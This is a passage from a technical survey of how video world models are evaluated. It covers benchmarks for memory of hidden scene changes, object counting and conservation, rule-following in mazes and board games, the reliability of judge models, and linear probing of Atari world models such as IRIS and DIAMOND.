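Other benchmarks help to separate restoring a scene that should be unchanged from updating one that should have changed, two abilities that people often group together as memory. *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests only the first, using static scenes. Eight models each generated 60 complete runs in which the camera leaves a view and returns, and a judge model compared the first frame with the returning one on a scale from 0 to 1. Genie 3 came first on every measure, scoring 0.947 for showing the same place and 0.820 for geometry when the camera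 returned.

Genie 3 is also one of the four models with no successes in StEvo-Bench. The two results don't conflict, because a model that is good at restoring a room can still fail to advance what happens in it. The online service may also have changed between the tests. None of the benchmarks in this section includes Genie 3's successor, Genie 4. Newer versions of other models don't consistently handle hidden change better. In a benchmark described below, Matrix-Game 3.5 did better than Matrix-Game 3, but LingBot-World v2 did worse than the original.

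Returning to a place from a new position is harder, since the model can't copy an old frame. Genie 3's geometry score was only 0.520 on these tasks. Si and colleagues also gave six open models genuine footage up to the moment of return, so that earlier mistakes could not affect the result. Matrix-Game 3.5 had the best geometry score from new positions in that setting, but scored 0.130 when it had to generate the whole run. Policy tests are more like generating the whole run, because the model has to continue from its own output.

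In *MemoBench*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use 360 reference clips, some rendered and some filmed, in which an object keeps moving or changing while the camera looks away. Their main automatic measure of memory, however, measures object permanence. It is a detector's average confidence that the object is present in the frames after the camera returns, with zero for frames where it finds nothing. A model would therefore still get credit for showing an ice cube that should have melted. Even so, the best of the ten models, HY-WorldPlay, scored only 0.582. LTX-Video came third with 0.330, largely because it hardly moved the camera, so the object never left view.

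Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *WorldMemBench*, test both abilities in nine models, with 200 static cases and 60 in which an event continues out of view. HY-WorldPlay led all seven measures of static memory but scored only 0.294 on the events, whereas LingBot-World scored 0.808. It is tempting to conclude that HY-WorldPlay remembers places and forgets events. But a video scores zero if the event doesn't visibly start before the camera turns away, so the overall score is a product:

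$$S_{\text{overall}} = p_{\text{start}} \times S_{\text{started}}.$$

For HY-WorldPlay this is $0.317 \times 0.928$, and for LingBot-World $0.933 \times 0.866$. HY-WorldPlay started only 19 of the 60 events, but it did slightly better than LingBot-World on those it started, which may have been the easier ones. Its bias toward static scenes mostly appeared before anything was hidden.

LingBot-World's score of 0.808 is the strongest evidence that a current model can update hidden state, but it is hard to reconcile with the 3.4% progress in StEvo-Bench. The 0.808 comes from more lenient scoring. A video earns partial credit on eight questions, and the judge may answer some of them from changes that happen after the camera returns, so a process that paused off screen and then resumed could earn points. Zhou and colleagues also report no check that the camera turned away in these 60 cases. LingBot-World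 did turn away in nearly all the static environment tests, but Ma and colleagues found that it tends to hold the camera still while something is happening. Measuring the camera's path in the event videos would show how much of the 0.808 comes from real look-away tests.

One return also doesn't show that a model will keep a scene stable. Over three successive returns, the average score for an object's appearance fell by 0.229. It still fell by 0.158 in the cases where tracking confirmed that the object had left and come back each time.

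### How memory can freeze a scene

A memory module, which fetches stored views when the camera returns, may not help with hidden change. Ma and colleagues tried VMem, which they chose because it handles a wide range of scenes. It restored the first frame almost exactly, but a ball that should have rolled down in the meantime had not moved. This is only an illustration, because VMem's pictures broke up so badly during camera turns that the researchers left it out of the scoring.

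We have good reason to expect the same from other models of this kind. If the camera leaves a scene in state $w_t$ and returns $k$ steps later, the model has to update that state $k$ times to draw the right picture. A stored frame gives the model a sharp picture of $w_t$ but no information about the $k$ updates.

Training then determines what the model does with that picture. Suppose the object has changed in a share $q$ of the camera's returns to it in the training video. A model that learns this frequency but not what causes the changes will redraw the object unchanged with probability $1-q$. In much of the relevant video, $q$ is close to zero because developers need footage with varied camera movement and, as Ma and colleagues point out, often get it by rendering static scenes. HY-WorldPlay's training data include renderings of reconstructed 3D scenes, and LingBot-World's include scenes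 from the game engine Unreal. In such footage, copying the stored frame is nearly always correct, and a better memory makes copying easier.

Access to old frames doesn't always have this effect. Zhou and colleagues ran LingBot-World v2 with three kinds of access to its past, changing nothing else. On whether events reached the right final state, it scored 0.592 with the full history, 0.600 with recent frames only, and 0.675 with a mixture of recent frames and older ones that showed the same view. The mixture was also best on the other three measures of events. Perhaps the recent frames help the model continue the event while the older ones help it restore the place, although the mixture also brought the camera back to the right view more often in the static tests.

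### Would better training data solve it?

If static footage causes the freezing, footage of hidden changes should reduce it. HyDRA is an early test, since its training included synthetic clips of objects leaving and re-entering the view. In WRBench it followed the requested camera path more precisely than any other model, but its returned-state score of 0.445 was the lowest of the 23 models. Lu and colleagues report that it reverted to the kind of scene it had trained on. HyDRA is only one model, and it differs from the others in design as well as training data, so its result can't show whether such footage helps.

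Lu and colleagues argue that the training objective matters too. They found no public training method that checks whether a hidden event ended correctly. They propose adding such a check but haven't tested it.

Other developers have designed systems to keep track of the hidden part of the world. LiveWorld updates hidden objects separately, but it scored only 0.600 on the returned state and sometimes brought back two copies of an object. *World Observer* (2026) generates a panoramic video alongside the ordinary one, so whatever leaves the agent's view stays in the panorama. A more radical option is to keep an explicit state outside the video model.

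### How far to trust the judges

Nearly all the results on hidden change depend on judge models. Ma and colleagues compared theirs with three people on 180 videos. On whether the process had progressed, the judge's answer matched a person's 79.5% of the time, and two people's answers matched 74.7% of the time. But most of the videos showed no progress, so raters who nearly always answered no would often agree. On a measure that gives equal weight to yes and no cases, where 0.5 is chance, the judge scored 0.644 and people scored 0.623. Individual verdicts from either the judge or people are therefore unreliable. The drop from 84.6% to 17.4% is much harder to explain by bad judging, because the judge would have to miss most of the progress in hidden cases after finding it easily in full view.

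In WRBench, the judge and human raters compared the returned state in 136 pairs of videos and preferred opposite videos in only eight. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between judge and human scores for events over 50 videos, but only 0.40 for questions about cause and physics. Chen and colleagues report 92.9% agreement for MemoBench, but they measured it on genuine reference videos, not generated ones with errors, so it is less informative than it looks.

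*World Observer* raises a different objection, that the judge can assess whether a returning object looks natural, but not where it should be after moving out of sight. A car that leaves the view at a steady speed has only one correct position ten seconds later, though many others would look fine. StEvo-Bench is similarly lenient about amounts, because its progress check tests only whether the process moved in the right direction. A pan that had warmed slightly would pass even if it should have been hot enough to start a fire.

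## Asked for three objects: do video models keep count?

Objects can vanish or multiply in plain sight as well as out of view. People use the word "counting" for two different abilities of a video model. One is producing the number that a prompt asks for, such as three cups. The other is conservation of number, which means keeping that number the same while the cups move, overlap and pass through a robot's gripper. If $N_t$ is the number of cups in the scene at frame $t$, then

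$$N_{t+1} = N_t + \text{cups added} - \text{cups removed},$$

where only a real event, such as the robot fetching a cup from another room, may add or remove one.

A model can produce the requested number of objects without conserving it, or conserve the wrong number. Asked for three cups, it might draw three and lose one in the gripper, or draw four and keep all four to the end. A robot simulator usually starts from a camera image that already shows the right number, so it mainly needs to conserve that number. Most published tests instead measure whether the model produces the requested number.

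### Producing the requested number

In *When Numbers Speak*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested open video generators on 210 prompts that ask for one to eight objects of up to three kinds, such as three cyclists and three mountain goats. A detection program, Grounding DINO, counted the objects in every frame. Each kind scores 1 in a frame if its count is right and 0 if not, and the video's score is the average over all kinds and frames.

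For Wan2.1-1.3B, the smallest model tested, accuracy was 68.7% when the prompt asked for two objects, 44.5% for three and 11.3% for eight. The researchers found two likely causes inside the network. Attention for nouns and verbs was concentrated on specific parts of the frame, while attention for number words was spread thinly across all of it. The compressed latents also make neighboring objects of the same kind hard to tell apart.

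Their correction, NUMINA, requires no training. It works with attention heads, the parallel units that relate parts of the video to one another and to the words of the prompt. It has four steps:

1. Run the generator partway, to step 20 of 50, when rough outlines of the objects have formed.
2. Pick the head that best separates individual objects and the head that best links the noun, say "cat", to places in the frame. Combine them into a map with one region per cat, and count the regions.
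3. If there are too few, copy the smallest region to a free spot near the others and keep it steady from frame to frame. If there are too many, erase the smallest.
4. Generate the video again, strengthening attention to "cat" in the added regions and suppressing it in the erased ones.

| Model | Correct number (%) | With NUMINA (%) | Same number in neighboring frames, without NUMINA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
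| CogVideoX-5B | 40.2 | 44.4 | 78.1 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 42.3 | 49.7 | 81.2 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 47.8 | 52.7 | 85.0 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 53.6 | 59.1 | 83.3 |

The gains are modest. For eight objects, the smallest model improved from 11.3% to 20.7%. Adding missing objects helped much more than removing extra ones (5.4 points versus 1.5), so the model's usual mistake was drawing too few. The method can also miscount, and in one case it counted parrots' heads and bodies as separate objects.

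NUMINA relies on a program outside the network to compare the number of regions with the number in the prompt. That works when the right number is known in advance and stays fixed. In a robot test, the right number of cups on the table depends on what the robot has done so far, so the program would need its own record of events.

The detector could have caused some of these errors, but people find the same pattern. In an older test, *Can You Count to Nine?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), people counted the objects in videos from ten generators of 2024 and early 2025. The best, Pika 2.2, produced the right number in 50% of videos. All ten did well with a single object (85% to 97%), but the best score for nine objects was 18%. Mochi-1 drew some of the most recognizable objects but had the lowest counting accuracy, 25%.

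### Would more data or a larger model help?

In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this question with still images, where they could control the training data. They pasted line drawings of animals, food and other things onto a plain gray background, 1 to 50 per image, so that every caption gave the correct number. They then trained three existing image generators, with 2.5 to 12 billion parameters, on 1,000 to 500,000 of these images. They tested the models by having them draw rabbits, which did not appear in the training images.

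No combination of model and data reached 23% accuracy. The first 1,000 images cut the largest model's average error from 13.8 objects to 4.3, but with 500,000 images it was 4.5.

The researchers conclude that the limit lies in diffusion models themselves. I think this goes too far. Every run had the same limit of 10,000 steps with 64 images each, or 640,000 images in all, so training on the largest dataset went through each image little more than once. The researchers also trained only small add-on matrices, leaving the original weights unchanged. The experiment shows that this kind of extra training doesn't teach exact counting, but a model trained differently from the start might still learn it. Among the video models in the table above, the largest was also the most accurate.

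More surprisingly, they found that the random noise from which a diffusion model starts largely fixes the layout of the image, while the text mainly determines what appears at each place. They combined each of 100 samples of noise with 3,000 prompts. Images that began from the same noise had objects in nearly the same places, whatever the prompt, and each sample tended to produce certain numbers of objects. With prompts for 30 to 50 objects, half the images from a given sample had counts clustered around a few values.

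The remedy was to mark the desired positions by weakening the noise inside one box per object. Training with this noise raised accuracy from 20.0% to 85.3%, while a prompt that listed every object separately reached only 25.8%. In more natural scenes with two to six objects, a similar method raised accuracy from 74.8% to 86.3%. As with NUMINA, the correct number came from a layout that someone supplied from outside the model.

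It is unclear how far this carries over to video. A model that generates frame by frame uses fresh noise each time, so an extra cup might appear wherever the gripper moves aside and uncovers part of the table. But one result from Sun and colleagues suggests that noise matters less in video, at least for small numbers. They generated five videos per prompt from different noise and kept the one with the best count. This raised Wan2.1-1.3B's score only from 42.3% to 45.5%. If each video had an independent 42.3% chance of a correct count, at least one of the five would be correct about 94% of the time. The score is an average over frames, so the comparison is rough, but the same prompts seem to fail with most samples of noise.

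### Keeping the number through the video

Direct tests of conservation are much rarer. *VBench-2.0* (2025) includes one, called instance preservation. Its prompts describe fast movement, collisions, falling objects and other situations where generators tend to merge, duplicate or lose things. A detector then counts the objects in each frame. Four models scored between 71.0% (CogVideoX-1.5) and 76.1% (Kling 1.6). Newer models may do better, but these scores show that keeping the number of objects constant was a separate problem from generating the right number.

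The last column of the table above looks like another measure of conservation. It gives the share of neighboring frames in which the detector found the same number of objects. But it reacts strongly to flicker and hardly at all to a permanent loss. Suppose a clip of 81 frames shows three cups and one vanishes for good halfway through. The number changes between only one of the 80 pairs of neighboring frames, so the clip scores

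$$\frac{79}{80} = 98.8\%.$$

Wan2.1-1.3B's score of 81.2% would mean about 15 changes per clip. If cups really appeared and disappeared that often, the video would look broken, so many of these changes are probably detection errors, which can happen when one object partly covers another. Running the same detector on real footage with a fixed number of objects would show how many of the changes are errors.

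A better test would start from a given image, as a simulator does, and compare the number of objects before and after an event, allowing for any that are hidden from view. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*. They gave nine video models the first frame of a simulated chain reaction and compared the results with the simulator's own video. In an audit of 90 videos, 84.4% of the first errors were inconsistencies in the scene or expected events that didn't happen. The other 15.6% concerned the later course of the chain, such as the order of events. Lost and duplicated objects are consistency errors, but the 84.4% figure doesn't show how common they were.

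A more favorable result comes from a narrow setting. *Extended Field of View Analysis for VideoGAN-based Trajectory Generation* (2026) compares 100 generated scenes of moving agents with 100 real ones. Agents appeared about equally often in both, and disappeared slightly more often in the generated scenes. This suggests that a specialized model of simple scenes can avoid most spurious appearances. But similar totals don't show that each event was legitimate, because an agent that vanishes mid-scene counts the same as one that leaves at the edge.

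People who use video models already try to prevent such errors through the prompt. *Neural Rendering Compiler* (2026) recommends stating that exactly one object of a kind exists in the whole video, that it never splits or duplicates while being gripped, and that "count drift" must not occur. But video models have low accuracy when asked for a specific number of objects, so there is little reason to rely on such instructions.

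None of these tests gives the model an agent's actions, so they don't measure how often a cup disappears in a robot simulator. In the ball experiments described earlier, objects sometimes disappeared after a collision, which suggests that errors are a particular risk when objects touch. Objects can also appear from nowhere, as in a robot rollout discussed later. In Minecraft, a model must also keep the numbers in the player's inventory correct, even though the items are not in the scene.

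### Judge models that miscount

A tester who wants to find such errors in thousands of rollouts will probably use a judge model, which may also miscount. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models on 2,600 simple videos. Each video shows 5 to 50 cubes or spheres of one color, which stay still while the camera turns. The models received ten frames from each video and had to state how many objects it showed.

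The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the exact count for 27.6% of the videos. On a subset of 104 videos, twenty people were right 90.8% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the best models. The people saw the same ten frames but could study them for as long as they liked. Their most common answer was correct for every video, so the scenes were not too hard to count.

These averages understate how well the models count small numbers of objects, such as three cups on a table. With five objects, GPT-5.4 was right on 95% of videos and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 93%. With 20 objects, GPT-5.4 was right on only 7%, although its answers were usually close. Some models gave certain numbers disproportionately often. LLaVA-Video-7B answered "20" for 716 of the 2,600 videos and never answered "40". It was therefore right on 95% of videos with 20 objects and on none with 40, so these two scores are poor measures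 of its ability to count.

Even a judge with 95% accuracy can raise mostly false alarms when the errors a tester is looking for are rare. Suppose it counts the cups at the start and end of 1,000 videos, with 95% accuracy each time and independent errors. If the world model lost a cup in 20 videos, the judge will count correctly both times in about 18 of them. But it will also miscount at least once in about 96 of the other 980, since $1-0.95^2 = 9.75\%$, and those miscounts can cause false alarms. Clutter and moving arms in real robot scenes could make this worse, though a judge that makes the same mistake at the start and end would raise fewer false alarms.

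Asking the judge directly whether anything changed creates the opposite problem. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 112 models videos in which a number, length, size or volume either stayed the same or changed. In a number task, for example, someone rearranges two rows of coins, and the model must say whether the rows still have the same number of coins. Each video in which the quantity stayed the same had a matching one in which it changed.

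Most models leaned toward answering "the same" for all four kinds of quantity. When the researchers replaced the frames with blank images, the models still gave this answer more than 70% of the time. Of the 112 models, 82 got both answers right in fewer than 10% of matched pairs, whereas random guessing among the three options would get both right in about 11%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of three models to get more than a third of the pairs right. People answered 98% of individual questions correctly. The study predates some current judge models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored the videos in What-If World and StEvo-Bench.

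The bias toward "the same" is the more dangerous error in a safety test. Suppose a robot has to put three knives away and one disappears from the video while the robot is holding it. The table ends up clear, so a judge that doesn't notice the knife disappeared will pass the run, although the real robot might have dropped the knife on the floor.

Testers can reduce the risk because they know how many objects the first frame contains. A program can follow each of them through the video and flag any that disappears without leaving the view or going into a container. It also has to search every frame for new objects that appear from nowhere. Requiring a change to last several frames would remove much of the flicker.

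The scoring method itself needs to be tested on videos with known errors. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (2026) does this with artificial videos of 20 objects, in which between 2 and 10 suddenly appear, disappear or change shape. Two of its automatic measures rose as more objects were altered, while a third barely changed. A tester could likewise delete a knife from ordinary robot footage and check whether the judge detects the change.

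## Mazes, board games and puzzles: do generated videos obey rules?

An ordinary program can read a chessboard or a maze from each frame of a video and check it against exact rules, whereas a judge model may miscount the cups in a cluttered kitchen. The program can also report whether the video reached the goal and where it went wrong, as *Temporal Backtracking Search for Test-time Generative Video Reasoning* (2026) points out. *S2PD* (2026) uses checks of this kind for several games. In Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each square of a grid switches on or off depending on its eight neighbors, every grid must follow from the previous one. In the fifteen puzzle, a sliding-tile game, every board must contain each numbered tile exactly once, so this check also tests conservation of number. In chess, the sides must alternate and each must always have one king.

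Almost the whole state of these games is on screen, so a model that breaks a rule has not simply lost track of something out of view. Othello's exact rules also make it convenient for testing what a network represents internally.

### Right last frame, wrong route

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *V-ReasonBench*, tested six commercial video generators on 326 problems, each with a starting image, an instruction and a correct final image. The problems fall into four classes:

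- Structured problem-solving: arithmetic, the output of a short program, sudoku and tic-tac-toe
- Spatial cognition: fitting shapes into holes, completing symmetrical patterns and connecting dots of the same color
- Pattern-based inference: sequences, analogies and rules shown by example
- Physical dynamics: blocks on slopes, water in connected vessels and the effects of temperature

Each model made five videos per problem and passed if the last frame of at least one was correct.

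| Model | Structured (%) | Spatial (%) | Patterns (%) | Physical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 72.0 | 36.8 | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Hailuo 02 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
| Veo 3.1 | 26.3 | 26.5 | 10.9 | 33.3 |
| Vidu Q2 | 0.6 | 5.9 | 23.6 | 36.7 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro | 5.1 | 13.2 | 3.6 | 23.3 |
| Seedance 1.0 Lite | 0.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 33.3 |

The models differ most on structured problems. They look much more alike on physics, where Sora 2 is three problems behind the leaders, but that class has only 30 problems.

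A correct last frame can hide a broken rule. In this maze, a ball starts at A and has to reach D:

```
+---+---+---+
| A   B   C |
+---+---+   +
| D   E   F |
+---+---+---+
```

The only legal route is A, B, C, F, E, D. But a ball that drops from A straight through the wall also ends up at D, and the two videos have the same last frame. To tell them apart, a program has to check every step from one state $s_{t-1}$ to the next:

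$$\text{success} = \mathbb{1}[s_T \text{ is the goal}]\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}[s_{t-1}\to s_t \text{ is legal}].$$

A single illegal step makes the product zero. While designing their benchmark, Luo and colleagues saw a generated mouse reach its cheese by walking through walls. They therefore left out mazes and favored problems in which, they argue, any error along the way would make the final frame wrong. But a model could write a wrong digit in a sudoku and correct it later. Their automatic scores agreed with human verdicts 97% of the time, but the human judges were also assessing the final frame.

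*VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared judging videos by the last frame with judging them as a whole. On 50 tasks in which the process matters, Veo 3.1 was right in 66% of videos judged by the last frame and 30% judged by the whole video, while Sora 2 was right in 70% and 24%. On the larger benchmark of 309 tasks, Veo 3.1 passed 28.2% when the judge model received one frame every two seconds, but only 15.4% when it received two frames per second. A ball can cross a wall in a fraction of a second, so a judge that sees too few frames will miss some violations. At one frame per second, Sora 2 scored 42.5% and Veo 3.1 scored 20.0% on the group of tasks made up of mazes, tic-tac-toe, sudoku and checkmate in one move.

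*RISE-Video* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 467 tasks in eight categories, from everyday physics to logic. A video counts as correct only if it gets full marks for reasoning, consistency, visual quality and, where relevant, physics. Hailuo 2.3 had the highest overall accuracy, 22.5%. In the logical category, which includes mazes, board games and video games, Veo 3.1 scored highest at 25.0%, while Sora 2 scored 11.9%. Judging from the percentages, this category has only about 40 tasks, so Veo 3.1 solved about ten.

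Within this category, the scoring differs from puzzle to puzzle. For mazes, a program follows the moving marker through every frame and gives half the reasoning score for staying out of the walls and half for reaching the target. For board games, the judge model compares the last frame with a picture of the solution. An illegal move earlier in the video would not affect that comparison, though the separate consistency score might reflect it. *RULER-Bench* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 40 kinds of rule-based task. It also ranked Veo 3.1 first, but found limited ability in all ten models.

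### Several attempts and a rewritten prompt

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They tested Google's Veo 3 on tasks it had not been specially trained for, giving it only a starting image and an instruction. In the maze test, a red circle had to move to a green one, and a program checked the whole video for jumps over walls or changes to the goal's position. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5-by-5 mazes, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

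The successful videos were legal throughout, but a maze counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$1-(1-p)^{10}=0.78 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.14.$$

This assumes that all the mazes are equally hard. If Veo 3 solves some nearly every time and others never, its average rate is higher, so the 78% could come from any single-attempt rate between about 14% and 78%. In a separate maze with a mouse and cheese, 2 of 12 videos succeeded.

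Li and colleagues report that Veo 3.1 scored 20% on the VIPER puzzles with one attempt and 55% with the best of eight. The model can produce a legal video more often when given more attempts, which is useful if a program can pick that video out. But a simulator has to give the right result for each action the first time, many times in a row. If 99% of steps are legal and errors are independent, only about 37% of 100-step rollouts have no violations ($0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$).

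The solution in a correct video may also come from a language model. In the service that provides Veo 3, a language model rewrites each prompt before the video model starts. It could solve a sudoku and list the missing digits in the new prompt, so that the video model only had to write them in the right squares. Veo 3 completed a simple 4-by-4 sudoku in 8 of 12 videos, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the solution probably came from the language model.

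In a test of this explanation for mazes, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve them from images on its own. The rewriter therefore probably did not solve the mazes, although Gemini did beat Veo 3 on small mazes written out as text. A rewriter may also have solved some of the structured problems in V-ReasonBench, where Sora 2 scored 72%, since arithmetic and short programs are easy for language models. Anyone with access to the rewritten prompts could check by reading them.

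### What training on one game achieves

The newest scores, from November 2026, come from a stricter test. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ViDecide*, count a video as successful only if it reaches the goal and every step is legal. They used four sets of puzzles:

- FlowFree, where colored paths have to connect matching dots and fill the board
- Sokoban, where a figure pushes boxes onto marked squares
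- Six planning puzzles, including sliding tiles and a version of the Tower of Hanoi
- Simulated robot tasks, in which two arms rearrange blocks

| Model | FlowFree (%) | Sokoban (%) | Planning (%) | Robot blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5, no special training | 0.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| Veo 3.1, no special training | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wan2.2-5B, trained, all frames together | 1.1 | 50.8 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
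| Wan2.2-5B, trained, piece by piece | 77.9 | 83.0 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| The same, after correcting its own mistakes | 84.4 | 90.8 | 82.2 | 78.0 |

The researchers tested Seedance 2.5 and Veo 3.1 on only 20 to 30 examples per set. Both models scored low even though the researchers reviewed the videos by hand and forgave minor errors. In an earlier test from *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Sora 2, Kling V3 and Veo 3.1 all scored zero on Sokoban, even though, according to Zhang and colleagues, that test accepts videos in which up to half the steps are invalid.

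Training on thousands of solved puzzles helps a lot, but the way the model generates video matters just as much. When Wan2.2-5B generated all the frames of a Sokoban clip together, 98.2% of its videos ended with the boxes in the right places, but only 50.8% were legal throughout. In the others, boxes vanished or reappeared, the figure split in two, or objects jumped across the board. When it generated the video in pieces, each based on the finished ones before it, 83.5% of videos reached the goal and 83.0% did so legally. This is probably because a model generating all the frames together can form the solved board early and then fill in whatever connects it to the start. Interactive world models have to generate video piece by piece, so they should be less prone to this error.

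Zhang and colleagues also concentrated training on frames that were almost pure noise, so that the model had to work out the next move. In a slightly noisy frame the next position is already visible, and the model learns to draw detail instead. On the robot tasks, this change raised the success rate from 33.3% with the model's default setting to 73.9%. Ordinary training may therefore teach a model much more about appearance than about state. That would fit the ball experiments, where the model gave less priority to features that covered few pixels.

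The model was trained on Sokoban puzzles with one to three boxes and partly generalizes to puzzles with more, solving 74% of those with four boxes and 54% of those with five. Not all of the failures may involve broken rules, because a player can also get stuck after making only legal moves.

Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* that a model can almost always play legally without playing well. They trained an image model to mark its next move on a picture of a Go board. The move was legal 99.8% of the time but the best one only 20.9% of the time. In Connect Four, a video model placed its disc legally 99.6% of the time. The prompt was fixed for each game, so a language model could not have supplied the moves through it.

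After training on up to three million chess puzzles, the video model found the best move in 56.4% of 10,000 new positions. Copying the move from the most similar training position would have worked in 18.6%. With eight attempts, at least one was right in 86.6% of positions. When the researchers altered one piece so that a different move became best, the model found the new move in 38.4% of cases and repeated the old one in 42.0%. It therefore did more than recall examples, but it often missed a small change that mattered.

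### Blocking an illegal move

In all these tests the model chooses the moves, whereas in a simulator the policy chooses them and the model has to show what follows, even when the policy attempts something impossible. A model trained on correct solutions may have had no examples of illegal attempts. A direct test in chess would be to command a rook to move diagonally and check that the board doesn't change, but in the chess experiments above the model only generates its own move.

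Tests of interactive world models can also leave this out. *WorldMark* (2026) discards routes that obstacles would block, so that models don't lose points for blocking movement through a wall.

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Non-penetrating World Models*, commanded six interactive models to move into obstacles. They used 100 routes through scenes from the game engine Unreal, whose exact geometry they knew. They counted a violation if the camera entered a solid object or skipped past it between frames, or if the obstacle vanished as the camera approached. The average violation rate was 74%, with LingBot-World 2.0 at 89% and HY-WorldPlay at 86%. Adding a text prompt about obstacles raised LingBot-World 2.0's rate to 94% and lowered HY-WorldPlay's only to 83%. In more varied scenes with fixed obstacles, the two models' rates without this prompt were 67% and 22%, so the violation rate depends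 on the setting.

The researchers suggest that training videos rarely, if ever, show a command failing because a wall is in the way. In these videos, a command to go forward is nearly always followed by forward movement, so the model has few, if any, examples from which to learn the exception.

Yet the models' activations contained much of the necessary information, even though the videos didn't reflect it. A probe detected all but 0.6% to 11.5% of the dangerous commands, depending on the model, before the next piece of video was complete. Dai and colleagues cut the average violation rate to 16% by replacing each dangerous command with a similar safe one.

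That works well for a game but could mislead a safety test. If a policy drives a robot into a glass door, the tester needs to see the collision, but the corrected video would show the robot stopping or sliding along the glass. The tester would miss the hazard unless they also recorded every replaced command. One of the six models, WorldPlay2, causes a similar problem without any correction, because it backed away from a wall when commanded to walk into it.

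Some models do block movement. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) describes a run in which Happy Oyster generated an obstacle in a character's path and then held the character against it, whatever the command. This lowered the model's score for following actions, so developers who aim for high scores on such a measure would have a reason to let characters pass through obstacles.

Rules that depend on quantities such as health are harder to infer from the picture than rules about walls. *StatePlay* (2026) shows examples from a fighting game in which an earlier model, ReactiveGWM, keeps an opponent standing and attacking at zero health and fails to produce a special move when the required meter is full. The StatePlay model predicts these quantities explicitly and gets both cases right, but a few chosen examples can't show how often either model fails. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) uses a game engine instead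 of the video model to handle health, inventory and collisions.

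## Atari, Othello and moving discs: reading and changing the state inside the network

In the obstacle tests, a probe could detect most of the dangerous commands, yet the generated camera still went through the wall. The video alone is therefore a poor guide to what the network contains. To find out which facts a network contains and uses, researchers have tried reading its internal state with probes and, in stronger tests, editing that state.

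### What a probe's score means

Let $h$ be the list of activations at one layer while the model processes a frame, and $y$ a fact about that frame, such as a ball's horizontal position. A linear probe estimates the fact with a weighted sum,

$$\hat y = w^\top h + b,$$

whose weights come from training on frames where the fact is known. The usual score on new frames is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

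A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always answers with the average $\bar y$ scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. A probe with a high score can still make large errors. At $R^2=0.85$, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.15}$, or 39%, of the fact's standard deviation. For a ball that is equally likely to be anywhere across a 64-pixel frame, that is about 7 pixels, enough to confuse a hit with a miss.

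Researchers also need to compare the probe's score with baselines, such as the same probe on raw pixels or on an untrained network with random weights. The untrained network shows how much the architecture contributes without learning. If the probe still scores well after the researchers shuffle the labels, the test is flawed.

### Breakout and Pong

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applies all three baselines to two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates frames by diffusion. Zhang recorded the models' activations on 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions from the game's memory. The table gives the best linear score for Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks.

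| Probe trained on | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are not evidence of abstraction, because a weighted sum of raw pixels does equally well. The ball's horizontal position is fairly easy to read from both models, but its vertical position is much harder. Even a nonlinear probe reached only 0.59 on vertical position for IRIS and 0.63 for DIAMOND. In Pong, which has no bricks, probes of both models scored at least 0.95 for the ball.

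The baselines are weak, which makes the models look better than they should. A probe that ignores its input can score about 0, so the pixel probe's score of −1.31 means that it overfit its training frames. A better-tuned pixel probe might locate the ball. The untrained network is also a weak baseline because it fails even on the paddle, which is clearly visible in the pixels.

Most of the information the probe finds in IRIS is already present before the transformer. The compression stage, which handles one frame at a time, already gives 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raises this to 0.85. The probe is mainly detecting a ball that is on screen at that moment, so this result is weak evidence of persistent state.

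Zhang then tested whether IRIS uses these directions. At one middle layer of the transformer, Zhang added $\alpha$ times the probe's direction to the activations. Zhang then used the KL divergence to measure how much the probability distribution over predicted tokens differed from the original. Larger additions shifted the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97 for the ball and the paddle.

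This is weak evidence, because a push in almost any direction would do the same. For small pushes in a direction $w$, the divergence grows with the square of their size,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\alpha^2\, w^\top F\, w,$$

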